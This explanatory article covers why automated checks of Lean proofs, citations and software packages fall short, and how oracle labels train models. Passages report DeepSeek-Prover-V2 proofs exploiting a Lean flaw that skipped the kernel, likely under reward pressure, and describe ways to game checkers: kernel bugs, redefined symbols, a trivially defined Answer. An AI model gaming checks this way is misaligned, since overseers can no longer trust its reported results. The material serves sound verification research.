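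The programs reported 4,833 findings, but this is not the number of faulty problems. One problem can produce several findings, and two of the miniF2F versions contain the same formal statements, so their findings are counted twice. Many warnings are also false alarms. When a language model reviewed the ProverBench warnings, it dismissed 35 percent and kept every confirmed fault.

The evidence is much stronger for 398 of the findings, which come with a certificate that a computer can check, such as specific numbers that make the statement false. Half of these, 199, are axioms in one release of ProverBench. FormalMath's full version has 141 certified findings among 5,560 problems, so they affect at most 2.5 percent of them.

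A benchmark can pass all these tests and still be unfaithful. The programs found no certified faults in the version of miniF2F released by the company Harmonic, but that version reduces the problem about a ∗ b to 2⁶ + 6² = 100. The formal statement is true and its hypotheses are consistent, so a program that reads only the Lean code finds no fault in it.

Unfaithful statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 problems with certified faults. Neither solved any, because the statements were unprovable. After the researchers corrected the statements, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two, so the faults had lowered both provers' scores.

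Formal statements that are too weak raise provers' scores. ProofNet#, a corrected version of ProofNet, restores missing parts of some problems, and the provers tested solved fewer of the corrected problems than of the originals.

The two effects can cancel out. Suppose a prover can solve half of all faithful problems, and a benchmark has 80 faithful problems, 10 impossible ones and 10 trivial ones. The prover solves 40 of the faithful problems, none of the impossible ones and all the trivial ones, so it scores 50 out of 100. This matches its true success rate on faithful problems, although a fifth of the labels don't measure its ability. A stronger prover that solves 90 percent of faithful problems would score 82, so the benchmark would show a gap of 32 points between the provers instead of 40.

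### Proofs with hidden gaps

Even with a faithful statement, an accepted proof may depend on something nobody has proved. If a file contains an axiom with the same statement as the theorem, a prover can prove the theorem in one line by citing the axiom. The kernel accepts this proof because it checks whether the theorem follows from the axioms, not whether the axioms are reasonable.

Benchmarks can create this problem by accident. They usually have `sorry` where the proof should go, so any later code can use the unproved statement as an axiom. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend a different keyword, `proof_wanted`, which displays a statement without letting other proofs cite it.

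Lean's code editor shows two blue ticks beside a proved theorem, but according to Lean's manual, they appear even if the theorem relies on an unfinished one elsewhere. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a proof relies on. Most ordinary proofs use no more than three standard axioms, and an entry named `sorryAx` means part of the proof is missing.

A proof checker also leaves a gap when a proof relies on compiled code. If a proof requires checking a million cases, Lean's kernel can do the calculation by its own rules, but slowly. The tactic `native_decide` instead runs the calculation as a compiled program and adds the answer as an axiom. The proof is then only as reliable as Lean's compiler and all the replacement code the program uses, and bugs in these have produced proofs of false statements. Recent versions of Lean add a separate axiom for each such calculation, so a reader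 can see where a proof relies on one.

A proof can also skip the kernel. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a tactic that searches the library could leave a gap without reporting an error. If a certain second error followed, Lean stopped before sending the theorem to the kernel, and the usual warning about `sorry` never appeared. The test program detected no errors and recorded a success. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this flaw, one in miniF2F and two in PutnamBench, a set of problems from a university competition. The model was trained with rewards based on Lean's results, which may have encouraged it to use the flaw.

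Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, show that searching a proof's text for `sorry` is not enough. They examined the axioms behind every proof that compiled and found that some of the smaller DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model's PutnamBench proofs passed the text search but depended on `sorryAx`. The axiom check removed 4 successes at 32 attempts per problem and 8 at 128. With a method that explores many partial plans, it removed 11 and 19, though they don't attribute the higher numbers to that method.

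### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel is a program, and a soundness bug in it can let a false theorem pass. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported such a bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, throughout its release history. Lean 4's kernel needed several fixes in the summer of 2026, and AI helped people find some of the bugs.

Patrick Hulin discovered a bug in Lean's kernel with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about sequences of whole numbers. The proof contained no `sorry`, but it exploited another kernel bug. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, a statement from which anything follows. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after the report, according to their account quoted in Tildes' *Postmortem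 for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

An independent kernel doesn't always help. Nanoda, a checker written in Rust, didn't share the bug behind the Collatz proof, but it had a different bug, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. In August, Lean's developers fixed further bugs. In one case, nanoda and the official kernel had both accepted the same bogus proof.

Flaws outside the kernel can make a bad proof look just as convincing. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a screenshot of a meaningless proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with blue ticks beside it. The security company had found, again with an OpenAI model, an error in the function that Lean uses to cut pieces out of text.

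An honest author is very unlikely to trigger bugs like these by accident. AI-written proofs are a greater concern, and Lean's manual puts unreviewed ones in the same category as malicious code. Still, developers can fix a kernel and recheck every old proof, which isn't possible for a citation check once the database has overwritten its records.

### Checking against a trusted statement

In a May 2025 discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Jason Rute proposed a stricter checker that would compare each proof with a reference statement and trace the axioms without relying on Lean's ordinary commands. Lean's *Comparator*, built for competitions in which AI systems submit proofs, now does this.

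The organiser writes a challenge file that contains the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. The competitor submits a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer where malicious code can do little damage, and exports the results. It then confirms that

- both files state the same theorem, including every definition the statement uses
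- the proof uses only permitted axioms
- the kernel accepts the exported proof

The first check prevents a competitor from changing the meaning of the symbols. Without it, a solution file could redefine `<` so that a difficult inequality became trivial but looked the same.

In its strictest mode, comparator runs several independently written kernels, and all of them have to accept the proof. According to Lean's release notes, someone could exploit the bug behind the Collatz proof even through comparator, which shows why this agreement is required. Comparator can't verify proofs that use `native_decide`, because the other kernels have no access to Lean's compiler.

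Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend comparator but say it doesn't address the flaw behind the three DeepSeek proofs. Lean's documentation suggests that it would address the flaw, because comparator itself runs the exported proof through the kernel. A theorem that never reached the kernel would be missing from the export or would depend on `sorryAx`.

Comparator's result is only as reliable as the challenge file. It also needs human review when the competitor has to supply part of the statement. Suppose a challenge asks whether a conjecture is true, and the competitor is supposed to define `Answer` as either `True` or `False` and prove that the conjecture is equivalent to `Answer`. A competitor can instead define `Answer` as the conjecture itself. The proof is then one line long and every kernel accepts it, but the question remains open. Lean's developers say that somebody must always inspect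 such answers.

### Version drift

A correct proof can fail to check under a different version of Lean or its main library, mathlib, because both change often. New releases rename theorems, revise definitions and alter tactics. A benchmark written for one release may not compile on another released a few months later, and a prover trained on one release may keep using names that a later one has dropped.

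Updating a benchmark can change what it tests. ProofNet includes a theorem about perfect sets, which contain all their limit points and have no isolated points. Lean's mathlib library had no definition of these when ProofNet came out, so ProofNet included its own. A later version uses the definition mathlib has since added. Mathematicians treat the two definitions as interchangeable, but in Lean a prover must show that they are equivalent before using a theorem about one to reason about the other. The newer version also lets a prover cite many mathlib theorems about perfect sets, which may make the problem easier.

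Several groups updated miniF2F separately, and at least five versions are in wide use. The versions contain different corrections, and some split the problems differently between training and testing. Research papers often don't name the version used, so a difference of a few points between two provers may come from the problems rather than the provers.

Staying with an old version of Lean keeps scores comparable but leaves its bugs unfixed. Vamshi and Yang ran their tests on Lean 4.15.0, which predates the fix for the flaw that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 exploited. They rechecked every proof's axioms, which is one way to use an old version safely.

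### Can a program check the meaning?

The deterministic programs that Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote can prove that some statements are faulty, but they can't prove that a statement is faithful, because the original problem is in ordinary language, which Lean can't interpret.

The team therefore also tested language models as reviewers. They collected 92 problems, mostly from reports of known errors or comparisons between old and corrected versions, and asked the models about six kinds of error in each. GPT-5.2 found 91 percent of the errors, but only 24 percent of its warnings were correct. It did best when a formal statement used the wrong definition and much worse when the translation subtly changed the logic. Errors are probably rarer in an ordinary benchmark than in this collection, so an even larger share of the warnings there would be false. Newer models may do better, but the result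 would still be a model's judgement.

Another approach compares a new translation with a formal statement that an expert has already approved, so it works only where such a statement exists. A program tries to prove each statement from the other. If any proof is allowed, the test can accept a translation with a different meaning, because any two theorems imply each other. For example, one can derive Fermat's Last Theorem from "1 + 1 = 2" by proving the theorem without using "1 + 1 = 2" at all. The test therefore has to restrict the proof to simple steps, and it then rejects some faithful translations that need a longer argument.

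Trying to prove a formal statement is a useful way to test whether it expresses what was intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, found a trivial proof of the formal version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nobody had noticed until then that this version was weaker than Erdős had intended. An unexpectedly short proof is a good reason to reread the statement, but the statement can still be wrong if the proof is long.

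### What people still had to check in 2026

AI systems produced so many formal proofs in 2026 that reading the statements takes substantial work. In September, OpenAI announced that AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that equations describing fluid flow can "blow up", as reported in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The company later published a Lean version of the argument with the paper. In October, it released 722 mathematics papers at once, many with Lean code.

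Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. A program that labelled papers "verified" whenever their code compiled would be wrong in all of these cases.

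An expert can read a short statement quickly. The blog gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This version looks right but is false, because the natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Long statements are much harder to check. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them absent from mathlib. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups, and considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. If a wrong definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it.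 But a definition broad enough to let extra groups onto the list might not have blocked the proof.

Rechecking a proof can also take a lot of computing power and memory. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. When the blog's author tried to compile it, the computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

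OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory shows most clearly how the work divides between a checker and people. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and the proof establishes that a mathematically well-defined version of it exists. OpenAI gave the Lean proof to five outside experts in physics and mathematics. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, said they were comparing its definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in both fields, and checking that the formal version agreed with the ordinary-language explanation. They announced the release of the proof six days later, with part of it still missing.

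Their statement of 25 November describes a problem that no kernel could detect. They left the validity of the formal proof to the computer and asked "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak. It established that a theory with certain properties exists, but those properties weren't enough to identify it as Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

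They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction rests on. Critics had objected to the committee withholding the material during its review, so on the same day the committee released everything else it had received from OpenAI, including further Lean proofs, and marked each item as unassessed.

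## Does a real package or citation mean a correct answer?

A formal proof can be valid and still prove the wrong statement. Similarly, a paper, court decision or package can be real but wrong for the use somebody makes of it. An existence check answers only the first of four questions about a source:

- Does it exist?
- Are its details right, such as the authors, year and page?
- Was it valid on the relevant date?
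- Does it support the claim or, for a package, do the job?

The US Supreme Court's decision in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, 505 U.S. 833 (1992), can illustrate all four. The court held that states must not place an "undue burden" on women seeking an abortion, and it overruled the decision in 2022. The table shows four imaginary legal memos that cite the case.

| Year of memo | Claim | Citation | Problem |
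|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | States must not place an undue burden on abortion | *Casey*, 505 U.S. 833 (1992) | None |
| 2021 | States must not place an undue burden on abortion | *Casey*, 505 U.S. 833 (1994) | Wrong year |
| 2024 | States must not place an undue burden on abortion | *Casey*, 505 U.S. 833 (1992) | Overruled in 2022 |
| 2021 | Police must tell suspects that they may stay silent | *Casey*, 505 U.S. 833 (1992) | The case is about something else |

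A program that looks up volume 505, page 833 finds the case every time.

### How often real sources fail to support the claim

Shi and colleagues built CiteAudit to check whether a cited work exists and whether the reference gives its details correctly, but not whether the work supports the claim it is cited for. In one of their examples, a reference cited a real preprint under a slightly altered title. Several other checkers accepted the reference, but CiteAudit found the preprint and reported the mismatch. Among references from real manuscripts, it caught 444 of the 467 faulty ones and wrongly flagged 149 of the 2,889 correct ones.

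*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked whether cited sources existed and whether the real ones supported the claims they were cited for. Three models with access to biomedical databases answered open research questions and produced 4,863 citations. About 35 of these, or 0.7 percent, had identifiers that didn't exist. Jeong's first count was more than ten times too high because it treated failed lookups as missing records. A model judge, GLM-5.1, then read the title and abstract of each real source and decided whether it supported the claim. Jeong repeated this step with a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7.

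| Model | Real citations judged | Full support | Partial support | No support | No support, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

Even by the second judge's count, sources that didn't support the claim were about fifteen times as common as invented ones. The exact rate is uncertain, because in a small spot-check, people without medical expertise flagged fewer citations than the judges did and agreed with them only moderately. Counting partial support as a failure would also raise the first judge's figure from 15.9 to 62.6 percent.

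One of the answers was that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91 percent effective, with a citation to PubMed number 34407296. That number belongs to an eye study with no mention of a vaccine. The efficacy figure was roughly right and the answer included the correct trial name, so only the PubMed number was wrong. A program that compared the trial's name with the PubMed record could have caught this error of detail without judging whether the cited paper supported the claim.

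Web search doesn't remove the problem. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions. For GPT-4o with web search, the cited sources failed to support about 30 percent of individual statements, and nearly half of the responses were not fully supported. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss that offers a possible reason. They looked inside a model that retrieves documents before answering and found that whether it attached a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement.

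A correct answer can also come with a bad source. Singh and Chandrasekhar (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, asked GPT-5 to answer 203 questions from a US examination for trainee orthopaedic surgeons and to give one reference with each answer. A reviewer checked the references for all 44 wrong answers and for 44 of the 159 right ones. The reviewer found that 22 of the wrong answers and 7 of the 44 right ones cited a source that was invented or didn't support the claim.

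Singh and Chandrasekhar report an overall rate of 33 percent, but wrong answers made up half of their sample and only about a fifth of the examination. Weighting right and wrong answers by their actual shares of the examination gives about 23 percent. The reviewer recorded invented and misused sources separately, but the published results combine them, so the figures don't show how many of them a lookup would have caught.

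### Keeping kinds of legal error apart

In 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 legal questions to GPT-4 and to three commercial research tools that search legal documents before answering. They first graded each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. They then graded the correct answers by their sources:

- **grounded** answers cited sources that supported their main claims
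- **misgrounded** answers cited sources that didn't
- **ungrounded** answers cited no sources for their main claims

"Hallucination-Free? Assessing the Reliability of Leading AI Legal Research Tools" counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or cited a source that didn't support its claims. It counted an answer as incomplete if it was a refusal or didn't cite sources for its key claims. By this definition, three legal research tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of the questions.

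Other researchers have misread that range as a rate of invented cases. Ovcharov cites it as the share of responses with fabricated citations, and remarks that the 15 to 21 percent from the sparse Ukrainian database looked like independent confirmation. But the Ukrainian figure mostly measured gaps in the database, while the American one measured false statements and misused sources.

Companies also used the word "hallucination" loosely. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations" for one of the tools. Magesh and colleagues point out that this is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. A tool that answered every question by citing *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision on school segregation, would also meet that standard.

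These tools are now old, but newer models still misuse real sources, as the Colombian study by Manrique and colleagues found.

### Real packages, wrong code

The four questions also apply to software. The JavaScript package `request` can still be installed from npm, although its developers deprecated it in 2020, meaning they advise against using it. Version 2.14.1 of the logging library Log4j is also real, but it contains the flaw CVE-2021-44228. A program can find both problems by reading npm's deprecation notice and searching a vulnerability database for the package and version, though the search will miss any flaw that nobody has recorded. If the model's code doesn't specify a version, the program first has to work out which one the installer would choose.

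Models also call functions that don't exist in real packages. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) ran code that six models wrote for three sets of Python tasks. They report that 8.1 to 40 percent of responses used a library feature that doesn't exist, although their detailed results for the three small open models range from 5.4 to 22.2 percent. The other three models were Claude 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so current models may do better.

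Some of these errors came from unclear tasks or tests, or from outdated code, rather than from invention. The researchers counted four kinds of error message, then examined a sample of 600 cases by hand. In two of the three task sets, more than 30 percent of the sampled cases came from unclear tasks or tests. The researchers also give `use_line_collection` as an example of an imaginary argument to a Matplotlib plotting function, but earlier versions of Matplotlib accepted it.

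Looking up a name in the documentation can settle some cases. *Hallucination Inspector* (2026) describes a model updating Android code that used the deprecated function `setAudioStreamType`. The model switched to the right replacement but passed it a setting based on `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, a constant that doesn't exist. A program can catch this error by searching the documentation for the constant. Calls such as `player.start()` are harder to check because the function may exist but belong to a different kind of object, so the program first has to work out what kind of object `player` is.

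Type checkers automate only part of this work. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested two, Mypy and Pyright, and judged by hand which errors such tools could ever catch.

| Task set | Sampled errors flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Could be caught in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| ODEX | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

Libraries don't describe their functions fully, so type checkers can miss errors. For example, NumPy's `random.choice` needs a one-dimensional list. If a model gives it a list of pairs, the code fails when it runs, but type checkers miss the error because the library's type information doesn't include the number of dimensions.

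Running the code catches these errors, but code that runs can still do the wrong thing. On DS-1000, 76.8 percent of GPT-4's programs ran without an error, but only 47.7 percent passed the tests. When another model used Pyright to repair the faulty programs, the share that ran rose to 82.1 percent, but the share that passed rose only to 48.7 percent. Tests can also be wrong. Some check a chart's title with only one of two valid functions, so they fail programs whose title can be read only with the other.

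### Checking quotations and dates

Quotations are the easiest part of a citation's content to check with a program. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) gives an example from a court filing that correctly cites *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a real case, but attributes to it a sentence about a "nondelegable" duty. A text search of the decision shows the sentence isn't there.

An exact search for quoted words could catch many errors that models miss. Verma took citations from US court opinions and legal briefs, changed the page number in some of them, and gave models the text of the wrong page. GPT-5 often accepted the altered citations. When it missed an error in a passage containing a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92 percent of the time. An exact search would also flag some correct quotations, because lawyers mark changes with brackets and ellipses, and a quotation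 may continue onto the next page.

A similarity score can be low for a fair paraphrase, and a quotation that matches its source may still not directly support the claim. *Evidotes* (2026) tested a tool that adds scientific evidence to health posts, and used a similarity score to compare the tool's quotations with their sources. A doctor reviewed the 20 quotations with low scores and found that 11 were fair paraphrases. Of 50 claims whose quotations had matched, the doctor found that the quotations directly supported only 43.

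A program can check whether a cited source is out of date if a register records when each law was in force, or which later cases overruled a decision. But this check can miss an answer that states outdated law and cites a source that is still valid. Magesh and colleagues describe an answer that stated the overruled rule from *Casey* and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a later case that discusses it. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, so the citation passes the check. Another answer presented a California decision called *Arturo D.* as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overruled it.

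### Where judgement comes in

No program can decide by a fixed rule whether a source supports a claim written in ordinary language. *MedCite* (2025) gave its human graders detailed instructions, which count a source as full support only if it directly addresses every key term. Support may be partial if the article discusses a class of treatments and the claim names one treatment in that class. The grader has to know which treatments belong to the class and decide whether a finding about the class applies to the one named.

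*When fluency outpaces provenance* adds the question of whether the source is adequate for the reader's purpose. A trial in adults may fully support the sentence "this drug reduces fever" but still be a poor basis for treating a baby.

Model judges make many mistakes on such questions. Verma's models caught at least 93 percent of citations to the wrong case, but a much smaller share of citations to the wrong page of the right case. The table shows results for court opinions, first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions to check that the cited page supports the claim.

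| Model | Wrong pages caught | Correct citations flagged | Caught, stricter instructions | Flagged, stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 36.4% |

If 50 of 1,000 citations gave the wrong page, GPT-5.4 with ordinary instructions would catch about 30 of them and also flag 124 correct citations. With the stricter instructions, it would catch 37 and flag 185 correct ones.

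The judge's explanation can mislead a reviewer too. For about two-thirds of the wrong pages that GPT-5 accepted, its explanation wrongly described the page as "expressly" or "explicitly" containing supporting words. One of these pages was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City, while the claim it was supposed to support was about how to read statements in context.

People also disagree. Verma's three legal analysts confirmed the expected label for 84 to 88 percent of the citations they examined, so some of the altered citations may still have supported the claim. In the study by Magesh and colleagues, two graders agreed on 85.4 percent of answers. *Generating Medical Errors*, an article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI) about an earlier version of the medical citation study, reports that a model judge agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with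 one another. A model judge can therefore be as consistent as an expert on some material, but its error rate on one kind of source is a poor predictor of its error rate on another.

### The case for checking existence anyway

Those who favour existence checks can accept all this evidence, because an invented source cannot support any claim and nobody needs to judge its relevance. Ovcharov's scoring formula gives an invented citation zero because, in legal practice, one fabricated citation can discredit a whole document. Courts may expect lawyers to check their opponents' citations. Verma cites a 2025 California case in which a lawyer had submitted invented authorities. The court declined to award sanctions to the other side, which hadn't alerted the court to the fabrications.

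Lookups also distinguish valid references from invalid ones more reliably than many models. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models with web search on 100 references, half of them valid, and their average accuracy was 38 percent, worse than guessing. The best model reached 56 percent, flagging all the invalid references but also 88 percent of the valid ones. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 correct references in one set but 1,379 of 2,889 in another.

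Checking whether references exist saves reviewers less time as models invent fewer of them. Jeong cites a study of mathematical writing in which almost 54 percent of references were fabricated. At that rate, a perfect lookup would remove about 540 of 1,000 references before anyone had to read them. At the 0.7 percent fabrication rate in Jeong's own study, it would remove 7 and leave 993, of which roughly 105 to 158 would not support the claims they were cited for.

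Jeong also suspects that readers trust a bad citation with a working link more than an obviously fake one, but hasn't tested this. A checking tool could reduce the risk by writing "record found" instead of "verified" and showing the record's title beside the claim. Readers could then notice a mismatch, such as the title of an eye study next to a sentence about vaccines.

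## What models learn when they are trained on oracle labels

A registry lookup can catch a package name that a model has invented, but the model may invent the same name again later. If a program rejects the answer and asks for another, it may get a second invented name. Developers can also train the model on the labels from these lookups, and Spracklen and colleagues point out that the improvement then remains when no checker is running.

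### Rewards, preference pairs and marked tokens

The earlier plotting script imports the real package `matplotlib` and the invented `quickplot`. A developer can use the lookup's labels to score the whole answer, compare two answers, or mark the individual names.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model using a score from a check, usually 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, traces the term to Tülu 3, a published recipe for the later stages of training a model. DeepSeek's R1 model then made the method popular. Older methods took the score from a second model trained to predict human preferences.

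R1 used an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model answers the same prompt several times. Each answer has a reward r and receives an advantage,

A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers pass, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. When the check requires every package to exist, the answer with `matplotlib` and `quickplot` scores 0, so training discourages both names.

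Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. An oracle can supply a pair by accepting one answer, w, and rejecting another, l. Training then reduces

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))]).

Here p is the model's current probability of giving a particular answer, p₀ is that probability before this training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how strongly a change in these probabilities affects the loss. The loss falls as w becomes more likely relative to l.

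The third method applies the labels to tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. It can encourage `matplotlib` and discourage `quickplot` within the same answer.

### Teaching a model not to invent packages

Spracklen's team calls its token-based method adaptive unlearning. Spracklen and colleagues sort the tokens into names that PyPI contains, names that it lacks, and everything else. The total loss is

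1.00 × reinforce + 1.25 × suppress + 1.00 × hold.

The "reinforce" term adds up −log p for the tokens in real names, so it falls as those tokens become more likely. The "suppress" term, −log σ(−β × log(p/p₀)), applies to invented names and falls as they become less likely than in the original model. The "hold" term applies −log p to the remaining text to keep the model writing as it did before. When an early version left this term out, the model got much worse at coding and its answers sometimes ran on indefinitely.

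In each round of training, the model answers each prompt five times, and a program labels the package names by checking them against a copy of PyPI's list. The model then trains on these labelled answers several times before producing new ones. When a prompt no longer leads to invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords the prompt so that it can't succeed by memorising the original wording.

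The researchers tested the method on two DeepSeek-Coder models and compared it with three earlier unlearning methods. Gradient ascent directly lowers the probability of invented names, and negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers it more gently. Partial model collapse (PMC) trains a model on selected examples of its own output. The coding scores are averages over four sets of short Python problems.

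| Method | Invented names, 7B model | Coding score, 7B | Invented names, 16B model | Coding score, 16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.2% | 67.0 | 27.8% | 77.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0 | 13.8% | 77.4 |
| NPO | 14.2% | 66.1 | 17.6% | 76.2 |
| PMC | 11.8% | 51.7 | 16.7% | 67.8 |
| Adaptive unlearning | 2.6% | 68.6 | 6.1% | 73.2 |

Adaptive unlearning removed 88 percent of the inventions in the smaller model and 78 percent in the larger one. The smaller model's coding score rose slightly, although its score on MBPP+, one of the four test sets, fell from 65.1 to 62.2. The larger model lost 4.2 points on average, and its score on the HumanEval test set fell from 81.1 to 73.2. Gradient ascent barely changed the larger model's coding score but left more than twice as many inventions as adaptive unlearning did. The researchers suspect that the larger model's coding got worse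 under adaptive unlearning because the model uses only about 2.4 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token, which scatters the training signal, but they haven't tested this.

Both kinds of label helped reduce invented package names. The smaller model still invented 12.1 percent of its package names with reinforcement alone and 12.4 percent with suppression alone. Suppression accounted for nearly all of the reduction in the larger model, which invented 7.1 percent with suppression alone and 24.1 percent with reinforcement alone. But the larger model's coding score was about ten points lower with either one alone than with both.

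Repetition and rewording also lowered the rate. It was 13.8 percent after one pass over each batch of answers and 4.0 percent after 14. Without rewording, it was 10.7 or 12.7 percent (the paper gives both figures), compared with 3.9 percent after six rewordings and 6.3 percent after ten. The main experiment also used six rewordings but reached 2.6 percent, so some of the smaller differences may be variation between runs.

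The experiment used only 20 training prompts, which Spracklen and colleagues chose because they made the original models invent many packages. The 40 test prompts were two rewordings of each training prompt. The results therefore show that the improvement holds when prompts are reworded, but not that it extends to new programming tasks. Both models came from the same family, and all the tasks were in Python.

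The labels show whether PyPI lists a package, but not whether the package is a good recommendation. In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked for a Python web framework and first favoured the invented packages `wsgi` and `asgi`. After training, it favoured `uvicorn` and `wsgiref`. Training reinforced `wsgiref` because PyPI lists it, but it comes with Python, so users don't need to install it.

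The training affected more than package names. KL divergence, a measure of how far the smaller model's word probabilities had moved from the original's, was 1.42 for questions about packages, 0.99 for ordinary instructions and only 0.08 for code.

### Court citations and surface clues

Ovcharov built preference pairs from 2,244 Ukrainian court decisions, without human annotators. The preferred text in each pair contained a citation from the decision, and the rejected text was the same except for a corrupted citation. After training on 1,795 of the pairs, a small Qwen model identified the preferred text in 99.7 percent of 224 separate pairs.

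The task was easier than that figure suggests. In about a quarter of the pairs, the false article number was between 9000 and 9999, higher than any article number in a Ukrainian code. The model could reject these citations by noticing a four-digit number beginning with 9. In about half, the program attached an article to an unrelated code, such as the Criminal Code in a text about a civil dispute. The model could detect these because the code didn't match the surrounding text.

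The remaining quarter replaced an article with another from the same code. The model must have got nearly all of these right too, since it made at most one mistake in each of three runs. It may have done so without knowing which law applies, by picking the familiar article number, which is usually the original because courts cite a few articles far more often than the rest.

Ovcharov had also intended some pairs to teach the model to avoid laws from the wrong period. But the program that produced these pairs ignored dates and chose a random article from another code, so the pairs couldn't teach the model about repealed laws.

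Ovcharov did not test whether the trained model cited better law when writing its own answers, which is a different task from choosing between two texts. Ovcharov also rejects the earlier claim that the graph could replace human oversight. A harder test would use neighbouring articles from the same chapter, or provisions that parliament had already repealed.

### Rewarding each step of a proof

A single score for a long proof gives little information about where the proof went wrong. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) therefore used Lean's messages about each tactic as well as its verdict on the whole proof.

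If a proof succeeds, every tactic scores 1. If it fails, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1. Later tactics count as failures even if Lean reports no error in them, because they build on an invalid step. The advantage for each tactic is

tactic score − share of the group's proofs that succeeded.

Suppose the third of a proof's five tactics fails, and a quarter of the proofs in its group succeeded. The first two tactics get −0.05 − 0.25 = −0.30, and the last three get −0.35. Training therefore discourages even the sound steps of a failed proof, though slightly less than the faulty ones. The method adds each tactic's number to the advantage for the whole proof, but only at the tactic's first token, which usually names the tactic.

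The gains were small. With 64 attempts per problem, the prover STP-Lean solved 56.7 percent of the 244 miniF2F test problems before this training and 59.2 percent afterwards, a gain of about six problems. Training only on the verdict for the whole proof gave about half that gain. On ProofNet, the score stayed at about 19 percent with either method. A second prover improved by less than a percentage point on each set.

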